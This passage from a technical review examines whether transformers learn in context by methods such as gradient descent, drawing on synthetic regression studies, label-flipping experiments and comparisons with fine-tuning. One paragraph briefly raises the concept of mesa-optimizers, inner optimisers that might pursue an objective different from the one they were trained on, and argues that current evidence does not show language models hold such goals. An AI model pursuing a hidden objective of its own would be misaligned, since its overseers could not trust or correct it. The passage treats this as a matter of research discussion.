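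Naim and colleagues distinguish two senses of learning a linear function from context. In the weak sense, the model's error is close to zero on prompts from the training distribution, which their models achieved. In the strong sense, the model works out the line's coefficients, a and b, from the examples, so it can predict any point on the line. They argue that a model using linear regression would do this exactly on clean data, and conclude that none of their models did.

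They suggest instead that the models store sequences from training and interpolate between those closest to the prompt, although they haven't shown that the models work this way. They argue that this isn't plain overfitting, because the training data contained no noise and were too large for the models to memorise.

*Re-examining learning linear functions in context* attributes the limits to memorised extreme values. Later work from the same group, *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, instead attributes the hard limit to the normalisation just before the readout, but gives further evidence against a learned algorithm. In the model trained with coefficients between −1 and 1, the squared error, as a fraction of the average squared output, rose from 0.00002 to 0.15 when the range tripled and to 0.65 when it was ten times as wide. Models trained on polynomials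 of degree 2 to 6 gave very similar curves.

Another test changed the range of the inputs without making them larger. The researchers trained a model on straight lines with x between 0 and 1 and tested it with x between −1 and 0. The error rose sharply, although the lines were the same.

They also looked for a cause inside the attention layers. If a head gives position j a share aⱼ of its attention, then 1/Σaⱼ² measures how many positions it effectively uses. This number is 1 when all the attention is on one position and 40 when 40 positions share it equally. For queries from a range nine times as wide as in training, it fell to about 1.8 in the first layer, so most of the examples had almost no influence there. But spreading the attention more evenly, either only during testing or throughout training, did not fix the failure. Narrow attention may therefore accompany the failure without being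 its main cause.

### Failures that a learned algorithm would share

Some of these failures could come from a learned algorithm, because gradient descent with a fixed step size also fails when inputs are much larger than those the step size was tuned for. In the toy prompt 1 → 2, 2 → 4, a step size of 0.2 halves the error in w at every step. If both inputs are three times as large, each step multiplies the error by −3.5, so the estimate moves further from the truth. If they are a third as large, each step removes less than 6% of the error.

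Garg and colleagues' transformer also did worse in both directions, with errors of 0.58 and 0.30. Naim and colleagues use a strong definition of learning that would exclude fixed-step gradient descent too, so a model that doesn't meet it may still have learned an algorithm.

This defence doesn't work for larger coefficients, because the predictions of gradient descent started from zero grow in proportion to the outputs. The transformers' failure on larger coefficients is therefore much stronger evidence for the critics than their failure on larger inputs.

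The mirrored range from −1 to 0 is less clear. Plain gradient descent on a and b would do equally well on both ranges, because changing the sign of every x only changes the sign of a. But preconditioned gradient descent might fail. x was never negative during training, so a preconditioner fitted to those inputs would correct for a positive correlation between x and the constant term. On the mirrored range the correlation is negative, so the correction would make it worse.

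Fixed-step gradient descent also can't explain some of the transformer's successes. When all example inputs lie in one orthant, they share a large common component, and the largest eigenvalue of (1/N)XᵀX is about 13, compared with about 3 on ordinary prompts with 40 examples. A step size suited to ordinary prompts would make gradient descent diverge on the single-orthant prompts, but the transformer's error on them was only 0.004. This fits the evidence from Fu and colleagues that deep transformers use something closer to a second-order method.

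The boundary values also do not show that the models recall stored functions. Straight lines are a poor test of recall because two numbers define each line, so nearly every test line from the training range almost exactly matches one of the 32 million training lines. Recall could therefore explain the models' success on those test lines, but not the error of 0.0006 in 20 dimensions.

### Functions outside the trained families

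The tests so far kept the type of function the same. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained models on two families of functions at once and then tested them on functions from neither. They used the same 9.5-million-weight architecture as Garg and colleagues but trained it on about a billion prompts.

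The models did very well on functions from the two families. One model was trained on equal shares of ordinary linear functions and sparse ones, which had only 2 nonzero weights out of 20. Its error on each family was about as low as that of a model trained on that family alone, so it could identify the kind of function from the examples with almost no loss of accuracy. Smaller models were worse at this, especially on the sparse functions.

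A model trained only on sparse linear functions made large errors on ordinary ones because it relied on sparsity that was no longer there. A model trained only on ordinary linear functions did poorly on sparse ones because it couldn't take advantage of their sparsity.

Yadlowsky and colleagues also varied the number of nonzero weights. With very few or very many, the mixed model's predictions were nearly identical to those of the matching specialist. With about 4, they fell between the two specialists' predictions. An ideal Bayesian predictor that considers both families plausible would also blend the two, so this result alone doesn't show that the model can handle a new kind of function.

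In a second experiment, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained the model on two families that differed more, straight lines and cosine waves of a single input, and it predicted both accurately. They then tested it on sums of a line and a wave in various proportions. Its predictions were reasonable when one of the two dominated, but were erratic and didn't follow the examples when both contributed substantially.

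In a sense, the training never specified what the model should do with such prompts. Every training function was either a line or a wave, so a Bayesian predictor with that prior would give the sum of the two zero probability. Least squares on suitable features could easily fit the sum, because it has only a few unknown numbers. The model had learned to choose between the two families, and nothing in its training rewarded learning to add them.

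Functions can also be rare in training without being absent. The waves' frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of the billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Predictions remained good for fairly unusual frequencies but got much worse for extremely rare ones. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on how well the training data cover the space of functions than on an ability to generalise.

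### Architecture and prompt length

In training, a model also learns how many examples a prompt contains. Lee and colleagues tested this with thirteen architectures: two transformers, three recurrent networks, two convolutional networks and six newer designs meant to replace attention. They trained each on prompts with up to 31 examples and tested it on prompts with up to 1,023.

Within the training length, all thirteen architectures learned from context. On linear functions in 5 dimensions, the best run of each had a normalised error below 0.02 with 31 examples. In-context learning therefore doesn't require attention, and the constructions in which an attention layer performs gradient descent can't be the only way to do it. The architectures differed widely in 20 dimensions, where the two convolutional networks still had errors of about 0.7 with 127 examples, while the transformers and two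 of the newer designs, Mamba and RetNet, matched ridge regression with 31 examples.

The table shows the best run of several architectures in 20 dimensions, with errors divided by the dimension. LSTM and GRU are recurrent networks.

| Architecture | 31 examples | 127 examples | 1,023 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 (transformer) | 0.0005 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 (transformer) | close to 0 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
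| Mamba | 0.0015 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| RetNet | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| GRU | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Ridge regression would have become more reliable with more examples, but the Llama 2 design did about as badly as always predicting zero, and the GPT-2 design did considerably worse. The recurrent networks started out less accurate but kept improving for a while beyond the training length. Lee and colleagues caution that the recurrent networks' best results came from a few lucky combinations of settings.

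Position codes account for part of the error on longer prompts. The order of the examples is irrelevant in linear regression, so a model needs positions only to match each output to its input. When Lee and colleagues removed the position codes from a transformer, it performed better on longer prompts, but its error still rose with length. In associative recall, the best transformers without position codes kept nearly perfect accuracy at all lengths, so the linear task must involve something else that depends on length. One candidate is a sum over the examples with a fixed multiplier, as in the gradient descent construction, but Lee and colleagues didn't look for this inside their models.

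### When generalisation reaches further

A new function that lies between the training functions is a much easier test than one outside their range. Raventós and colleagues' models passed the easier test when the task pool was large enough. Models can also generalise beyond the range, but most of the success so far has come from widening the training distribution.

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* measured the error this causes. The researchers trained the same 12-layer model on straight lines, with inputs and coefficients drawn from four ranges, and tested it on inputs between −1 and 1. The table gives its squared errors.

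| Range in training | Test coefficients up to 1 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 4.3 | 27 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,200 | 2,500 | 2,100 |

The model trained on −10 to 10 was by far the best on large coefficients. It was only moderately useful on small ones, where always predicting zero would give an error of about 0.44. Naim and colleagues had already described this as a dilemma between precision and range. The squared-error loss probably causes part of it. When typical training outputs are around 30, an error of 0.3 on a small function barely affects the loss, so training does little to correct it.

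The researchers tried dividing each prompt's outputs by their own scale and multiplying the prediction by that scale afterwards, but this did not avoid the dilemma. Predictions far outside the training range improved, but the error inside it rose from 0.000009 to 0.10. The researchers also repeated the scaling tests with random two-layer networks in 10 dimensions, where the model's error on ordinary prompts was 0.23 of the average squared output. The error rose to 0.79 when the outputs were ten times as large, and to 0.77 when the inputs were only three times as large. The greater sensitivity to inputs is therefore not limited to linear functions.

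Garg and colleagues found that increasing model capacity considerably reduced the error on skewed inputs and different orthants in most cases, even when it made little difference on ordinary prompts. They found no clear trend for scaled inputs. Models that differed only in their random seed also gave very different results on scaled inputs, even in 10 dimensions, so this test needs more than one trained model.

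Transformers handle combinations of functions better when their training includes some combinations. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) compares a baseline trained on separate base functions with a model that also trains on combinations of them. Transformers could generalise within a type of problem when their training included the corresponding combinations. The researchers also trained a baseline on four base functions, with as many samples as the other model, to test whether more data alone would have the same effect. The benefit of training on combinations fits Yadlowsky and colleagues' emphasis on coverage. A model trained on sums of functions has learned a wider task family that includes new sums.

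## Judging what the results say about language models

A small transformer trained on random linear functions can fit a new linear function from examples in its prompt. This doesn't show whether a language model does anything similar when it continues "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", because the two kinds of model differ in almost every way that could matter.

### Differences between the two settings

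| | Standard synthetic experiment | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Every prompt consists of examples of one function | Next-word prediction on text, little of it laid out as examples of a task |
| Tasks | One function class, the same in training and testing | Many kinds, which nobody has listed |
| Inputs | One vector of numbers each | Words, often many tokens each |
| Outputs | One number | Often free text |
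| Prior knowledge | The scale, noise and shape of one task family | Facts, word meanings and countless familiar tasks |
| Instructions | None | Usually a description of the task |
| Size | About 10 million weights | 7 billion in LLaMA-7B, 540 billion in the largest PaLM |

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) gives most weight to the difference in training. A model trained only on example prompts learns that its input will be pairs followed by a query, whereas in a language model, in-context learning emerges as a by-product of predicting text.

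Shen and colleagues also point out that two claims are often confused. The synthetic experiments and constructions support the claim that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The claim about language models would have to hold for any weights produced by training on text and for any well-defined task. The researchers concede that this may be too strong. A single counterexample would refute it but leave open whether some language models use gradient descent on some tasks.

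Garg and colleagues concluded that ordinary transformers, trained in the ordinary way, can encode complex learning algorithms. But they wrote that it "is still open" how far large language models behave like this.

### Attention as implicit training

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studies models trained on ordinary text and argues that their in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new examples.

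Their argument starts from a linear layer with weights W₀. Gradient descent on the inputs xᵢ adds a matrix Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ to these weights, where eᵢ is the error signal for example i multiplied by the step size. For a new input x, the layer's output becomes

W₀x + Σ eᵢ (xᵢ·x).

As in the one-layer construction, attention without softmax computes Σ vᵢ (kᵢ·q), a sum of the same form as the second term. Here q, kᵢ and vᵢ are the vectors that Q, K and V produce. For example, if the vectors kᵢ are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the values vᵢ are 2 and 3, and q is (1, 1), attention gives 2 + 3 = 5. A linear layer that had learned the weights (2, 3) would also give 5 for the input q.

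An attention head does not necessarily perform gradient descent just because both compute weighted sums. A head that copies a word from earlier in the prompt also computes a weighted sum of values. The sum amounts to gradient descent on a useful loss only if the values are the errors of that loss, and whether they are depends on the trained weights. Von Oswald and colleagues found such weights in a single linear attention layer trained on regression. Language models also use softmax, which the argument leaves out.

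Von Oswald and colleagues nevertheless conjectured that language models learn in context by mechanisms similar to those in their regression models. They expected their results on linear attention to "only explain a limited part of a complex process", and thought gradient descent might be one of many methods. As part of their case, they showed how an induction head, a type of copying circuit, could be a special case of learning by gradient descent. Garg and colleagues noted that the sudden drop in their training loss resembled a jump in a language model's in-context learning, which other researchers had attributed to induction heads forming. Both parallels are suggestive, but many kinds of network learn in sudden jumps, and a copying circuit can be explained without gradient descent.

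Von Oswald and colleagues also called their trained transformers "mesa-optimizers", meaning trained networks that themselves run an optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, partly out of concern that such a network might pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. In the regression models, the inner optimisation fits a linear function to one prompt during the forward pass.

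The single linear layer can accurately be called an inner optimiser, since its weights match those of a gradient step. But its objective is only the squared error on a few examples in the prompt. This objective disappears with the prompt, and lowering it is what the outer training requires. The result shows that training can produce an inner optimiser, but it gives no reason to think that a language model has lasting goals of its own. It is still a conjecture that language models contain even this modest kind of optimiser.

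### Giving synthetic tasks to language models

Researchers can also test a language model directly on functions that are unlikely to be in its training data. Garg and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPT-3 reached non-trivial accuracy on small data tables and on learning problems in one and two dimensions. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained small transformers on Boolean functions, then tested language models on the same functions.

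One experiment used GPT-2 with all its weights frozen and trained only a small network at each end, one to turn bits into vectors and one to turn the final vector into an answer. On conjunctions over 28 bits, this model did somewhat better than nearest-neighbour lookup, which here copies the label of the most similar example. It did much better than a frozen transformer of the same shape with random weights, but its accuracy was well below the near-perfect accuracy of transformers trained in full.

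They then designed a task around this method. Each prompt had 100 inputs, the first 20 with random labels and the rest with the labels lookup would give them. The frozen GPT-2 labelled these later inputs almost perfectly, and some of its attention heads attended to the label of the nearest earlier input. The random transformer did little better than chance, so GPT-2 must have learned this mechanism from text. But the two trained networks may have arranged the inputs to suit the mechanism, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 uses it in the same way when it reads text.

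The other experiment left the language models unchanged. Bhattamishra and colleagues wrote the inputs as zeros and ones, asked each model to act as a learning algorithm, and tested 100 random functions for each prompt length. On conjunctions and majority functions of up to 7 bits, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B all did at least as well as nearest-neighbour lookup. With 15 bits, GPT-4 still did slightly better than lookup.

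Bhattamishra and colleagues stress that there are 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of 7 bits, but the test drew from much smaller classes. For each bit, a conjunction requires a 1, requires a 0 or ignores the bit, so there are only 3⁷ = 2,187 conjunctions of 7 bits. The general idea of a conjunction probably appears many times in a language model's training data, in program code for instance, but the model still has to work out from the examples which conjunction applies.

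Short inputs also make lookup easy. There are only 32 possible 5-bit inputs, so after 50 uniformly random examples, the query has already appeared with its answer about 80% of the time. With 15 bits and 100 examples, this happens in about 0.3% of prompts. GPT-4's small lead at 15 bits is therefore better evidence of learning than the higher scores on shorter inputs. It shows that the model used the examples for more than exact lookup, but not how it used them.

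### From formal languages to ordinary text

*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) provides the clearest case of a synthetic finding that carried over to language modelling, and that finding has little to do with gradient descent. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues trained models to continue strings from random formal languages. Each language came from a small machine that moves at random between states and emits a symbol at each move. They tested the models on languages from machines not used in training.

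Transformers did much better than recurrent and convolutional networks, even those that had performed similarly to transformers on other synthetic tasks. Results on linear regression and associative recall are therefore not enough to rank architectures by how well they learn in context, let alone to predict how well they will learn from text.

The transformers' predictions closely resembled those of an n-gram model, which counts what followed earlier occurrences of the last few symbols. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues found attention heads suited to this kind of counting. These heads generalise induction heads by matching several preceding symbols instead of one.

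They then built such heads into language models with 340 million weights and trained them on ordinary text. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, fell by up to 1.14 points, or 6.7%, from about 17 to 16.

A mechanism found on synthetic data led to a measurable improvement on text, which is stronger evidence of transfer than a similarity between two formulas. But the improvement came from adding heads that implement the mechanism, so it doesn't show how much an unmodified language model relies on such heads. If the model had already been making full use of the mechanism, adding more of it should have helped little.

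### Comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues tested the link to gradient descent on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. They first objected that, at LLaMA's size, the one-step construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in K and Q zero, along with about 75% of those in V. The real matrices contain far fewer entries close to zero. This objection is weaker than it looks, because rotating the hidden vectors and adjusting the matrices to match can fill a mostly zero matrix with nonzero numbers without changing the calculation. A few heads could also carry out the calculation while the rest did something else.

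In another language model, GPT-J, the weights kept changing during the part of training studied, while in-context learning on a news classification task stayed about the same. So a match with one particular set of weights can't explain the ability, although many sets of weights could implement the same algorithm.

Their next argument is about the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, so if in-context learning were equivalent to it, reordering the examples in the prompt would not change the output. But LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied considerably across 10 orderings of 8 examples, and more than they did after fine-tuning with methods that do depend on order.

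This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, but not an approximate one. The small GPT-2-style transformers trained on regression also process examples in order, but their predictions come close to those of least squares, which doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

In the main comparison, they gave LLaMA-7B 1, 2, 4 or 8 examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same examples for 200 passes and then tested it without them. They used four classification datasets and several learning rates. In-context learning was usually more accurate and improved faster as they added examples. Fine-tuning needed far more data to reach comparable accuracy, as the results for fine-tuned models show:

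| Dataset | Accuracy with 8 examples | With 512 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGNews (topic of a news item) | 42% | 69% |
| CB (whether one statement follows from another) | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of a film review) | 49% | 75% |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 36% | 65% |

Some of these scores are below what guessing between two labels would give, because the model could answer with any word in its vocabulary.

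Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next words under in-context learning and fine-tuning. The two methods shared fewer of these words than two prompts with the same examples in a different order did. They concluded that the methods probably work differently. But most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes also had little overlap, so by this measure two runs of gradient descent would also look like different methods.

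The experiment tests Dai and colleagues' claim more directly than von Oswald and colleagues'. Fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights, and a model with 7 billion weights can easily overfit 8 examples. Von Oswald and colleagues instead proposed gradient descent on a small model that exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning only the matrix V in one middle or one late layer, and again found a gap, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search every subset of weights. The results count strongly against treating in-context learning as ordinary fine-tuning, but they hardly test the idea of a small inner model.

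Adding a phrase such as "Think step by step" to a prompt can improve a language model's answers, even though the phrase contains no examples to fit. This is a further problem for any account of in-context learning based only on gradient descent.

### Changing the labels

If a language model learns a mapping from examples, changing the labels should change its answers. Min and colleagues report in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that random labels barely hurt performance. This seems to be evidence against such learning, but random labels are a poor test for a model with strong prior knowledge.

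Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning, and expects one label in ten to be wrong. Each correctly labelled example multiplies the odds by 9, and each reversed one divides them by 9. After 16 random labels, eight correct and eight reversed, the odds are back at 1,000 to 1. Four reversed labels in a row would instead lower them to about 1 to 7. A model that learned perfectly from its examples could therefore ignore random labels and still follow reversed ones.

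Wei and colleagues tested reversed labels in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023). They used six two-way classification tasks with 16 examples per class and gradually increased the share of reversed labels. Small models kept giving their usual answers. A larger OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% accuracy to 22.5% when all the labels were reversed. Reversing every answer would have brought its accuracy down to 9.7%, so it fell about 84% of the way there. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to the level of guessing.

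Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", whose meanings give no help. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, the versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights were close to chance, while the version with 540 billion was well above it. The largest models could even learn high-dimensional linear classification with such labels. Of the tests in the study, this was the closest to the synthetic regression experiments.

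Instruction tuning, which trains a language model further on tasks phrased as instructions, made the models better at learning arbitrary labels but also more reliant on the usual meaning of familiar ones. It raised the accuracy of the smallest PaLM with the labels "foo" and "bar" by 9.6 percentage points, almost to the level of the untuned version with 62 billion weights. With reversed labels, the accuracy of untuned PaLM fell as low as 31%, but that of the tuned models never fell below chance.

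These results refute the idea that language models always ignore the labels in the prompt. They are weaker evidence that the models can learn new functions. A model that can already tell positive film reviews from negative ones only has to learn which kind is labelled "foo", a single yes-or-no fact, whereas in the standard regression task the model has to find 20 continuous numbers. The linear classification result is more relevant to the comparison, because there the model can't rely on word meanings instead of fitting the examples.

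### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The language models in these tests date from 2019 to 2023, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Wen and colleagues found in 2026 that models switch between memorised and flipped label meanings during training, which suggests that size isn't the only thing that determines which meaning a model uses.

Other recent work returns to the idea of implicit training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that examples in the context have the same effect on a transformer block as a particular change to the weights of its feed-forward network. Let a be the attention layer's output for the query without the examples, and a′ its output with them. If the feed-forward network starts with the weight matrix W, the smallest change that makes up for removing the examples is

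ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|².

If a = (1, 0), a′ = (1, 2) and W is the identity matrix, then ΔW is [0, 0 ; 2, 0]. The changed matrix, W + ΔW, turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), which is the vector the unchanged matrix would have received as input with the examples present.

The equivalence is exact and doesn't require linear attention. But it also holds for a model with random weights, and for prompts that contain no task, so it can't be evidence that a model learns. Each query also needs its own ΔW, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. In a one-layer regression model, however, Dherin and colleagues approximated these changes with a single matrix fitted to up to 100 queries.

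Dherin and colleagues also write the weight changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they note that this is a matter of algebra, since any sequence of changes can be written this way. For example, if a weight rises by 3 and then falls by 1, these are gradient steps with step size 1 on the losses −3w and w. A stronger claim requires showing that the losses measure success at the task. They do this for linear attention with suitable weights, where they recover one ordinary step of gradient descent on the squared error.

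Their experiments also used linear regression. In a trained transformer, the implicit changes to the feed-forward weights and the changes from actual fine-tuning lowered the test error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. Shen and colleagues had made a similar comparison on LLaMA-7B and found a clear gap. The methods differ in detail, but the contrast suggests that even a well-tested regression result may not hold for a language model.

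Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, proved an exact equivalence for a block modelled on Gemma, Google's family of openly available language models. This brings the theorem closer to current architectures. But it still only shows what a block's output equals, and doesn't show whether training on text makes the block fit the examples by any particular method.

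Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, studied prompts in which each example comes with a score. They compared in-context learning with REINFORCE, a training method that makes high-reward outputs more probable. Self-attention can compute a reward-weighted sum similar to the one in REINFORCE, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In tests on several language models, the outputs shifted towards high-scoring examples, and attention weights correlated strongly with the scores. This is direct evidence that language models use the scores, but a model that simply imitates the examples marked as good would show much the same pattern.

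Another approach is to make the synthetic prompts more like real ones. *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance* (Lin, Bharti and Lee, 2025) does this by adding the equivalent of an instruction. Each prompt begins with a table of candidate functions, all of which assign 0 or 1 to a small set of inputs. Examples of one of the functions follow, and the model has to predict labels and, at the end, name the function.

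This table supplies knowledge that would otherwise have to come from the weights. The label of one input gives no information about another if any assignment of zeros and ones is possible, but when the prompt lists eight candidate assignments, three well-chosen examples can be enough to identify the right one. After three examples, the transformer predicted about 95% of labels correctly with the table and about 80% without it.

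The transformers identified the right function almost every time when familiar functions appeared in new combinations, and about 80 to 90% of the time when the functions themselves were new. Training on more functions also helped more when the prompts included the table. As Lin and colleagues raised the number of training functions from 8 to 32, accuracy on unseen functions at a late position in the prompt rose from 80% to about 99% with the table, but only to 90% without it. A threshold for task diversity measured on examples alone may therefore not apply to prompts with instructions. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that real instructions are rarely so explicit, and that their functions come from a small finite set.

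### Evidence that would justify the inference

To show that a language model can learn new functions from its prompt, researchers need only study its answers. As in the synthetic experiments, they can compare its accuracy on functions from a large class with the best accuracy that recall or lookup could reach. The 15-bit test on GPT-4 is a start. A stronger test would use current models and longer inputs, and would compare the model with good learning algorithms as well as nearest-neighbour lookup. It would also have to stop the model from writing and running a regression program, which would solve the task without providing evidence about the forward pass.

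Supporters of the claim that language models use gradient descent have to specify the inner model, its loss and where the transformer stores the current estimate, because otherwise almost any change can pass for a gradient step. They can then choose prompts on which gradient descent, ridge regression and lookup give different answers. If the language model's answers match those of gradient descent, the next step is to find the estimate in the hidden vectors, replace it with the estimate from another prompt and check whether the answers change to match, as Gibson and colleagues did with Markov chains.

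Even then, the model might use the method only for numerical puzzles. To rule this out, researchers would have to switch off the same components during ordinary tasks, such as classifying reviews as "foo" or "bar", and check that this harms learning from examples more than general text prediction.

Small language models could connect the two settings, because researchers can control everything in their training text. Researchers could train a model on text without lists of input-output pairs, then test whether it fits new functions from examples and by which method. Adding small numbers of these lists to the training text would show how much the ability depends on them.
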